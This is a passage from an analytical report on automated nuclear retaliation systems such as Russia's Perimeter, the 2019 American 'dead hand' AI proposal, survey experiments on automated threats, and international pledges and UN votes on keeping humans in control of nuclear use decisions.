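This seemingly reassuring result assumes that the links are no more likely to fail when the sensors give a false signal. A large conventional strike on Moscow could cause both, because its explosions would shake the ground and raise the air pressure, and might also cut the cables to the General Staff. In that case, the third figure should be the chance of losing the links given that the sensors have reported an explosion, which might be 0.5.

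| Condition | Unrelated failures | One strike causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has switched the system on | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensors falsely report a nuclear explosion | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All links are down, given the false report | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| The crew launches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a false launch | 5 in 10 million | 250 in 10 million |

Raising only the third figure, from 0.01 to 0.5, makes the risk fifty times larger, although nobody has removed a safeguard. The increase would be the same whatever the other three numbers were.

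A war would probably change those numbers too. If conventional missiles were falling on Moscow, Russian leaders would be much more likely to switch the system on. Raising the first figure to 0.9 brings the risk to 2,250 in 10 million, or about 1 in 4,400. The crew might also be more willing to believe that a nuclear attack had happened. But conventional explosions do not normally release a burst of radiation, so a system that required a radiation signal would be less likely to mistake them for a nuclear attack.

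The example shows that the safeguards need to have different causes of failure. It also shows that the crew matters most in a crisis, because that is when the off switch provides the least protection. It can't show how dangerous Perimeter is.

The comparison must also include any false launches that a backup prevents. Suppose that without a backup the yearly chance of launching at a false warning is 1 in 10,000, and that a trusted backup halves it. The backup would then prevent 500 false launches in 10 million such years. That is more than the 250 it would cause if one strike could trip both conditions, but far fewer than the 2,250 it would cause in wartime. Whether automated retaliation reduces the overall risk therefore depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

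### Threats that leave something to chance

The risk of an unintended launch is an argument against automation, but Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped much of nuclear deterrence theory, explained why a government might want that risk.

A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schelling's answer, which is the core of brinkmanship, was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government takes steps that make nuclear war more likely to start without anybody choosing it, and leaves the opponent to decide whether to let the danger continue. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together in *Out of the Loop*. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe him. But if he moves closer to the edge, both could slip, and the other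 may give in to get him to stop.

Suppose that a government values a disputed territory at 1 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. It would never start a nuclear war to gain the territory, but it would accept a risk of one of up to 1 percent. If its opponent values the territory half as much, the opponent will accept only 0.5 percent. The first government can then create a risk of 0.7 percent and expect the opponent to back down. Using this method often is dangerous, because a hundred crises at 0.7 percent each would bring the chance of at least one nuclear war to about 50 percent.

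Schelling also discussed giving up one's own choice altogether. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window gains a great advantage, because the other driver can no longer count on him to be sensible and swerve. This works only if the other driver sees him do it, and they will crash if both throw out their wheels.

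An automated launch system commits a country to retaliate by removing its leaders' chance to back down, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. Giving officers launch authority in advance is a weaker commitment, because an officer can still decide not to launch. A computer carries out its program even if the result is suicidal, unless somebody has programmed it to take that into account.

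Scholars disagree about how well such threats work. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked an assumption behind brinkmanship, that great wars can start because leaders lose control of events. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* recounts his argument that this belief rests to an extraordinary degree on one reading of the July 1914 crisis. If leaders rarely lose control, an opponent has less to fear from a threat that leaves something to chance. But automation would weaken this criticism, because it would create a real way for a war to start without anyone deciding at the time to start it.

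Perimeter fits the theory badly. A government that wants to frighten its opponent has to show that it can no longer back down, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. By most accounts the system also responds only to nuclear explosions, so it could not back up a threat to use nuclear weapons first, though similar technology with a different trigger could.

### How British voters and MPs reacted to an automated threat

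Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of Poseidon, tested whether automation makes such a threat more effective. *Delegating Destruction* (2026) reports their three survey experiments in Britain. The first two surveyed the public, with 800 people in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. The third surveyed 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

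The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia, still under Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version humans keep control of the launch, while in the other AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning network detects a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on.

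Members of the public read one of these versions, assigned at random, while the MPs read both in random order. The first survey included a sentence saying that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers dropped it from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. They measured the threat's credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and its effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join in the strikes anyway.

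| Did automation... | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| make the threat more credible? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |
| reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| raise the perceived risk of an accidental launch? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

In the first survey, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. But 42 to 47 percent supported crossing it. The researchers had also expected an automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already shifted opinion about as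 much as it could.

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though they put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 percent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for retreating. The surveys did not test either explanation, and a difference of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is only about ten people.

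Automating the threat also mattered less than making it explicit. The 2025 version of the study includes a milder scenario in which Putin warns NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the first survey, 35 percent of people thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after this vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat, whether automated or under human control. Among MPs, an explicit threat under human control raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale compared with the vague warning, and automation added another 0.18. A government that wants more leverage could therefore get most of it by making an explicit threat while keeping its weapons under human control.

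The survey has other limitations. Respondents knew they were not facing a real attack. MPs are not usually nuclear experts, and most would have no part in the decision. Those who read both versions could easily see what the researchers were comparing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this had little effect on people's answers.

The experiments also tested a different kind of system from Perimeter. Their hypothetical computer would use nuclear weapons first, in response to conventional missiles or aircraft, while Russia's leaders were still alive. The results are therefore some evidence that a government might be tempted to automate a threat, but they do not show whether a backup system for retaliation makes nuclear war less likely.

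Another gap is that the scenario told people the system was real and switched on, while in a real crisis NATO would have to work that out for itself. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) take up this problem in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. If automation gives a government leverage, that government has a reason to pretend that it has automated. It could hardly prove its claim by publishing the program, since an enemy could search the code for weaknesses. Leaders also tend to dislike giving up personal control, which makes the claim harder to believe.

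The article argues that people might still believe it if, for example, the government were losing a war or known to distrust its own army. Intelligence might help confirm it, and even a reasonable suspicion might make an opponent hesitate. This is plausible, but the surveys did not test it.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They report that credibility among the public rose by over 13 points, slightly more than in the first survey, probably because the figure comes from the second. They advise NATO countries not to build automated launch systems, and recommend that NATO rehearse its response to an automated threat. They also want governments to announce in advance that they will punish anyone who builds such a system, for example with sanctions. They favor a binding agreement against automated launch, although they admit that checking compliance might be impossible.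 Their best suggestion is probably to make second-strike forces harder to destroy, because a government that does not fear decapitation has less reason to automate.

### The American proposal of 2019

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand* that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). Adam Lowther worked at a research institute in Louisiana, and Curtis McGiffin at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

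Their main concern was what they called attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut this to 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes. They feared the existing command system could be too slow for a president to understand an attack, choose a response and get an order out.

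They presented four options:

- build forces and command links that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains;
- improve intelligence about enemy preparations and adopt a policy of striking first;
- station weapons close to Russia and China to put them under the same time pressure, in the hope that they would agree to arms control;
- develop a command system based on AI.

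Under the last option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter. The AI system would not wait for the leadership to die, and it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

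The best argument for Perimeter is that it let leaders wait for explosions before retaliating. The American system would instead act on warning data while the missiles were still in the air, so a false alarm could lead directly to a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. A city destroyed by mistake would not recover as the market did.

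Lowther and McGiffin also wrote that, once the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, Perimeter would have deterred the kind of attack it was built for. The claim seems doubtful, because American intelligence failed to understand the 1984 test, and the Soviet Union had dissolved more than a year before Blair's article appeared.

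The proposal drew much criticism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. In a more detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien denied that the new Russian weapons had changed the strategic balance. Over a long distance, the Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile and gives the president more time. Poseidon can't reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Above all, some American missile submarines are always at sea, so a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation.

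O'Brien also doubted that a computer could understand a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see every piece. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and in a war it would destroy many of them. A system that reacted strongly to missing data might launch by mistake, while one that ignored missing data might miss a real attack.

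Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that AI was only one of four options and that the title was meant to provoke attention to a neglected subject. He argued that critics expected perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and in groups. He added that an AI system would have layers of protection, as existing nuclear safety systems do, and he expected the technology's limits to shrink within years.

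Lowther was right about the last point, because AI has advanced enormously since 2019. But this progress doesn't resolve O'Brien's objection about false and missing data. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that greater ability is not enough if an opponent can manipulate the system's inputs. Layers of protection would help, but each takes time, and the proposal was made because there might be only six minutes.

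There are also ways to protect retaliation that leave the decision to people. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, spare communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. He also suggested giving submarine captains a letter of last resort, sealed instructions like those British prime ministers write in case an attack destroys the government. In a September 2019 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed a policy of deciding under attack, in which the president would order a response during the attack but the forces would carry it out only after a delay. This would ease the pressure to launch at once on a doubtful warning. Like the letters, it works only if enough weapons survive, a condition much easier for the United States to meet than it was for the Soviet Union.

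American law now discourages the proposal. According to AI Frontiers, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, considers this principle necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed what it means. He would like the nuclear powers to discuss automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Automation would then prevent launches instead of starting them. Designers would still have to ensure that a firebreak could not block a genuine order, or leaders would again fear that they could not retaliate.

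## The 2022 US, British and French pledge, and Russia's absence from it

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of the actions that lead up to and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join them, and it made no comparable promise to other governments until 2026. But there is no public evidence that it refused. The three governments drafted their text without Russia, five months after it invaded Ukraine, and the clearest public request for a matching Russian statement came only in May 2024.

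### From an American recommendation to a joint promise

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had created to advise on AI and security, proposed such a promise. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. The Arms Control Association had lobbied the commission for this. It had also asked for "automated escalation tripwires", which would block an escalatory move until a human approved it. These resemble the firebreaks that Kimball, the association's director, now advocates.

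The commission regarded the promise as a restatement of existing policy. It quoted a Pentagon handbook's statement that using nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President". Russia's 2014 military doctrine also reserves the decision for the president, so by this standard Russia already had the rule, but it had not assured other governments that it would keep the rule when using AI.

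Russia could have done so at the start of 2022 through the P5 process, the regular consultations among the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. On 3 January the five states' leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The next day Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, proposed widening the talks to outer space, missile defence and "even AI", as The Japan Times (2022) reported. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later.

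In its defence AI strategy that June, Britain made its own promise to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. It strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

The joint pledge followed within weeks. On 29 July France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the NPT review conference that opened in New York in August. The paper lists measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In one of them, the three governments promise, in line with what they call long-standing policy, to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use.

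### What "informing" and "executing" cover

"Informing" refers to the work before a decision, such as detecting a launch, judging whether it is real and drawing up possible responses. "Executing" refers to what follows, when officers transmit the order, check the codes and fire the missiles. The pledge's wording therefore requires people to take part in the warning and the launch as well as the decision. If it covered only the decision, a government could keep it by having a president approve whatever a computer recommended and letting another computer launch the weapons.

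The pledge applies only to "critical" actions, which the governments did not list. They presumably did not mean that a person must check every radar return. The American commission had expected AI to help with early warning, particularly by comparing several sensors so that a fault in one would not cause a false alarm.

The pledge doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to simple automation. The same list also commits the three governments to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do. This supports the pledge, because a rushed leader could hardly question the software's output.

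In October 2022 the Biden administration included a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

### Whether anyone asked Russia to join

In its first paragraph, the working paper condemns Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and it does not address Russia as a possible partner. The three governments called on Russia to stop its nuclear threats and recommit to the January statement. Their ministers repeated this call in a statement that the UK government published in August, but neither appeal was about human control.

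The United States, Britain and France called on all relevant states to declare moratoriums on nuclear tests and to stop producing the material for nuclear warheads. The item on human control has no such appeal. The three did offer the whole list for the conference to endorse, which would have given Russia a way to accept the principle. But Russia blocked the conference's final document because of passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, so the conference did not endorse the list.

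No Russian diplomat could have signed a paper with that first paragraph. This explains why Russia is not a signatory, but not why it made no separate statement, which could have been a single sentence.

The war had also damaged the forum in which the five might have agreed on one. Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* that senior contacts all but stopped after the invasion. He says officials two levels lower kept meeting, though less often, and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Some participants found these talks more substantive than the senior ones.

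Russia chaired the process in 2023 and 2024 and could have put AI on the agenda. It held meetings in Riyadh in February 2024 and in Geneva that July. Its press releases on them, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), give little more than the dates and places and do not mention AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, wrote that the process did not cover AI and nuclear weapons.

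Specialists had more freedom to discuss human control over nuclear use. In 2023 Saltini brought together experts from all five countries for confidential talks, and found that all five states stressed human oversight of nuclear decisions and accepted the idea of a human in the loop, though it was unclear whether they meant the same thing by it. The talks gave no sign that Moscow found the principle itself unacceptable, although they were not government negotiations.

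The US government was slow to ask for more. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states begin with a system for notifying one another of missile launches. Breaking Defense reported that he mentioned keeping a human in the loop as one of the measures that might follow. Deccan Herald reported that the White House would seek a global accord on human control.

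Yet in 2023 the United States dropped the nuclear clause from its own main initiative on military AI, a political declaration that it invited other countries to endorse. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that the February draft contained the language on human control and involvement. It was removed by November because consultations with allies had suggested that the topic needed "much more discussion". If America's allies were not ready to endorse the clause, Russia's silence in the same period is less surprising.

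On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, made the request directly. He told reporters that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" and that such a statement would be very welcome in a P5 context, according to The Edge Malaysia. Fox News reported that Dean also said the United States would never defer a decision on nuclear use to AI.

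No public Russian reply to Dean is known. The following month, Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, was asked whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of competition over AI. He said that it could, because its work on deterrence would protect it for decades, Reuters reported. He did not address who would make decisions about nuclear use. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* expected Moscow to add the issue to the wider set of security questions it wanted to negotiate with Washington. That would be consistent with Moscow seeing a promise on human control as something to trade.

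In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on responsible military AI (REAIM). Its Blueprint for Action repeats the 2022 wording on human control almost exactly. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not sign. GZERO Media reported that the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Russia was therefore absent for different reasons on different occasions. It had no part in drafting the 2022 paper and no seat at the 2024 summit, so its missing signature on those texts is not evidence of its policy. It could have answered Dean, and apparently chose not to. That is some evidence that it was reluctant to give Washington what it asked for while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. It is very weak evidence that Russia wanted to automate a launch, especially since Karakaev,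 the commander of its missile forces, publicly rejected later that year the idea of replacing people with AI in the launch decision.

### China's statement of November 2024

The White House disclosed in 2024 that China had refused to commit to human control over nuclear use. China changed course within months. On 16 November Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that this was China's first such statement.

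The statement by Biden and Xi left Russia as the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states without a commitment to human control over nuclear use. It also showed that a government could stay out of the Western texts and still accept the principle in a setting that suited it better. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) noted that China and the United States were in a dispute over exports of advanced computer chips at the time. Xi could still make the promise at a meeting with Biden, whereas Russia's senior contacts with the West had almost ceased.

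China promised less than the three Western governments had. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform or execute it. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) stressed that the statement was not binding. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that China has not made clear what it means by human control. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China returned to older wording about keeping "relevant weapons systems" under human control, without singling out nuclear weapons.

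### Would Perimeter and the British letters pass?

Whether a real system is consistent with these promises depends heavily on their wording. Perimeter is a good test because nobody outside Russia knows whether it still has a duty crew.

Perimeter would probably satisfy the 2022 pledge if its crew is free to refuse. People would fire the command rockets, so a human would control the most important step in executing the decision, though a strict reader might object that the silo missiles would then launch without their own crews. It is harder to judge whether Perimeter would meet the pledge's requirement for human control in "informing" the decision. That depends on whether the officers establish for themselves that an attack has happened, as Hoffman described, or a machine does it for them, as in Thompson's account.

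Perimeter without a crew would not meet the pledge, which requires human involvement in the critical actions that inform and execute the decision. Sensors would establish the facts and a computer would launch the rockets. A defender could argue that a human decided when an official switched the system on, and that the machine only carried out a conditional order. That argument is stronger under the Lima statement, which refers to "the decision to use nuclear weapons". If switching the system on counts as that decision, a government could install an automatic trigger and claim that it had kept its word.

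Britain has its own plan in case an attack kills the prime minister. Each new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are secret, but published accounts describe the options as retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command or leaving the choice to the commander.

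Britain's letters of last resort meet the 2022 pledge's standard of human control fairly easily. The submarine's officers have to find out whether Britain still has a government, and its crew has to launch the missiles, so no decision has to be left to a machine. The letters fit less well with the British promise of human political control "at all times". The prime minister who signed the order may have died days earlier and could not have known when signing it who would attack or why, and if the letter leaves the choice to the commander, no politician makes it.

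A Perimeter crew, like a submarine commander, acts for leaders it can no longer reach. The crew has less time, because it must act while its rockets and the remaining missiles survive, whereas a submarine hidden at sea can wait and listen for news. The crew could also launch most of what was left of an arsenal, rather than just the missiles of one submarine.

The table below shows how the wording of the three promises alone would apply to these arrangements. The last row adds a case that involves no backup system.

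| Arrangement | Joint pledge, 2022 | British strategy, 2022 | US-China statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with a crew that can refuse | Probably passes | Doubtful: officers decide, not politicians | Passes |
| Perimeter with an automatic trigger | Fails | Fails | Arguable: a person switched it on |
| Letters of last resort | Pass | Arguable: the politician may be dead | Pass |
| A president approves an AI recommendation within two minutes | Unclear | Passes | Passes |

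### What the pledge is worth

The last row points to the most practical criticism. No nuclear power is known to be planning an automatic trigger, but all five see value in AI that detects threats and supports decisions, according to Saltini. The word "informing" seems to bring such advice within the 2022 pledge, but the three governments did not explain what it requires. An officer who glances at a recommendation before passing it on is involved in some sense. The pledge does not guard against the automation bias that Su and colleagues warn of.

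The central term, "human control", is also vague. Governments may take it to mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop or something else. The Arms Control Association wrote in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers still had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan want governments to specify how much control they require and to limit the kinds of AI they allow. Saltini suggested a moratorium on putting high-risk models, such as large language models, into nuclear command, which would be more precise than the pledge but no easier to verify.

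Outsiders cannot verify the pledge. As with the 1984 test of Perimeter, foreign observers could not use sensors to distinguish a crew from an automatic switch, and an officer could control the equipment one day and a computer the next. As a modest remedy, Countryman proposes that all five states use a common procedure to review their safeguards against accidental nuclear war and publish the results. Governments could still conceal things in these reviews, but they would have to describe who does what.

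The American commission acknowledged in 2021 that such promises could not be verified, but still defended them. It called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma and argued that countries would have less reason to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not doing so.

That argument describes what game theorists call an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, automating alone at 2, automation by both sides at 1 and being the only one to hold back at 0. It will hold back if it expects its rival to do so, and automate if it expects its rival to automate. A believable promise can therefore help both sides reach mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, automating alone would be worth more than mutual restraint, say 4, so each government would automate whatever the other promised.

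Whether an American pledge could reassure Russia depends on why Russia might automate. A pledge could help if Russia feared only that American computers would act faster than its own leaders. But the Soviet Union considered an automatic trigger because it feared a decapitation strike, and American missiles could kill Russia's leaders even if humans decided to launch them. The commission conceded a similar point in a footnote, saying that some leaders may trust machines more than people to carry out their orders and that a political agreement is unlikely to change their minds.

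The better defence of the pledge is that a shared rule can begin with a few states, and this one has spread. More than 60 countries supported the three allies' 2022 formula in 2024, and China accepted a narrower version. Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle, and India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. The United States also maintained its commitment after a change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

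Repeating the promise doesn't make it more precise. The European Leadership Network welcomes the Lima statement as a precedent but also criticizes it as imprecise. Still, a public commitment makes an automatic trigger harder to propose inside a government, because opponents can point out that the country has promised not to build one. Other states can also quote the commitment when they ask questions. Until 2026, they had no such commitment from Russia on nuclear weapons to quote, only a doctrine that names the president as the decision-maker and a general's remark in a newspaper.

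## Russia's 2025 vote at the UN and its own 2026 statement

In late 2025 Russia voted against a UN resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. Three months later, in a report to the other members of the NPT, it said that human involvement in its own nuclear affairs was decisive and that technological progress would not change this. A government can hold both positions if it accepts the principle but doesn't want other countries to tell it how to apply it. The United States, Britain and France also voted no, although they had pledged human control in 2022. Russia's statement brings it closer to their pledge in principle, but the wording is so general that it rules out very little.

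### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico started consultations on the resolution in July 2025. On 30 October it presented the draft to the First Committee, where UN members discuss disarmament and international security. The Mexican delegate said the text would cost nothing and would not create a new body, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

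The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), became resolution 80/23 on 1 December. In it the Assembly:

- demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone;
- urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this for systems with AI, put it into practice, and rule out such systems starting a decision on nuclear use by themselves;
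- stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control;
- puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

The demand covers every nuclear command system, but the request for published policies covers only those that use AI. If Russia had fitted Perimeter with an automatic trigger that used seismic sensors and fixed rules, it would be defying the demand, but it could answer the request in full without mentioning the trigger.

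The resolution isn't legally binding, so the word "demands" overstates its force. The request is weaker still because governments could leave out anything that might harm their national security. But to show how it puts human control into practice, a government would have to describe roughly who checks a warning and who can stop an order, which is more than any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has offered.

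The preamble takes note of the US-China statement of 2024 and of the British and French promise, and urges "other similar explicit declarations". Russia was the only one of the five without a declaration to mention. The text doesn't name Russia, but Russian diplomats almost certainly realized that it applied to them more than to the other four.

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates this vote to 6 November, but it must have been earlier, because by 3 November delegations were already explaining how they had voted. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted no. China, India and Pakistan abstained,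 so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution.

### Russia's objections

The Russian delegate spoke on 30 October, before the committee voted, and urged other countries to join Russia in voting no. Putin had announced the Poseidon test the day before. The American delegate brought up that test in the committee a few days after the Russian speech.

Russia's main objection was that AI in nuclear command should not be separated from broader strategic stability. The objection has some merit, because a promise of human control does not reduce the fear of a decapitation strike that makes automation attractive. From Moscow's point of view, the resolution would have restricted a possible response to that threat without reducing the threat.

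This argument would delay a simple promise until a very difficult negotiation succeeds. Talks on strategic stability would have to deal with missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and probably Ukraine. If Russia already keeps people in charge of nuclear use, it would lose nothing by confirming this before those talks succeed, unless it wanted to keep automation as an option or use the promise as a bargaining chip.

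Russia also argued, according to RSIS's summary, that the Assembly should not take up the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it. In the transcript, the delegate asks for discussions "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential", since they touch on extremely sensitive issues. This wording is weaker than the summary because it leaves some room for other countries and does not require the nuclear-armed states to hold their discussions first. The group it describes also seems to include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are outside the P5 process.

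Australia, which voted for the resolution, agreed that the nuclear-weapon states were integral to any future discussions. Only those states know how their command systems work. But countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from an accidental nuclear war, so they have good reason to ask questions even if they can't design the safeguards.

The delegate's last objection was that the resolution was premature, because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. Without shared definitions, the delegate said, any declarations or commitments would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

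This is Russia's best argument, and some of the resolution's supporters had similar doubts. Switzerland voted yes but complained that the text neglected what is special about ensuring human control in the nuclear field, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Yet the lack of definitions is a reason to start work on them, which the resolution called for in its third paragraph. Even without an agreed definition, some systems are clearly not under human control, such as a computer that launches missiles after everyone in the bunker has died.

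Russia's objection would also apply to its own statement of 2026, which uses the terms "human involvement" and "judgment" without defining either.

### Why the authors of the 2022 pledge also voted no

The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, RSIS reports. They were right about the text, because the preamble mentions opportunities mostly for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent. It does not acknowledge that AI might help an officer recognise a false alarm.

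That seems a weak reason for a no vote, since other countries with the same complaint abstained or voted yes. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia and Switzerland voted yes but would have liked more on how AI could reduce nuclear risks. Switzerland also abstained on one paragraph because it thought the text confused the general risks of digital systems with those specific to AI.

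RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states were also wary because even a non-binding resolution creates expectations, and they did not want the Assembly to make a habit of setting expectations about their command systems. The United States also disliked international rules on AI more broadly. Klare reports that it voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It warned that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The committee passed that resolution by 166 votes to 5, with Russia also voting against.

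China gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states but abstained rather than voting against the resolution. Pakistan, which has urged all nuclear-weapon states to promise human control, also abstained. It argued that the resolution covered too few of the risks, because AI could affect nuclear weapons outside the command system as well. Pakistan added that the resolution ignored differences in how countries run their systems and how much they disclose.

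Mexico had softened the draft to win more support. Egypt voted yes but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back". Even the weaker text did not gain the support of the governments whose promises it quoted, so the wording was probably not the main obstacle.

The vote is poor evidence that Russia wanted to automate anything. Britain and France opposed a resolution that cited their own promise with approval, and nobody concluded that they had abandoned it. Unlike Russia, though, they had that promise to point to when critics asked about the vote.

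### The passage in Russia's national report

Russia published an advance version of its national report on 2 March 2026, according to Nikolai Sokov in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). NPT members agreed in 2010 to submit such reports. Much of Russia's report repeats its existing policy documents, but the passage on human involvement was new. *Strategic Simplicity* describes it as the first such line its author had seen from Russia.

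In the passage, Russia first restates the rule that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. It then writes that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including "strict control" by the country's highest military and political leaders. It calls this approach "an absolute constant" as technology advances.

This is the English version in Strategic Simplicity, which does not name a translator. The Arms Control Association uses what it labels an unofficial machine translation, in which human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" and the leaders exercise "strict oversight" instead of "strict control".

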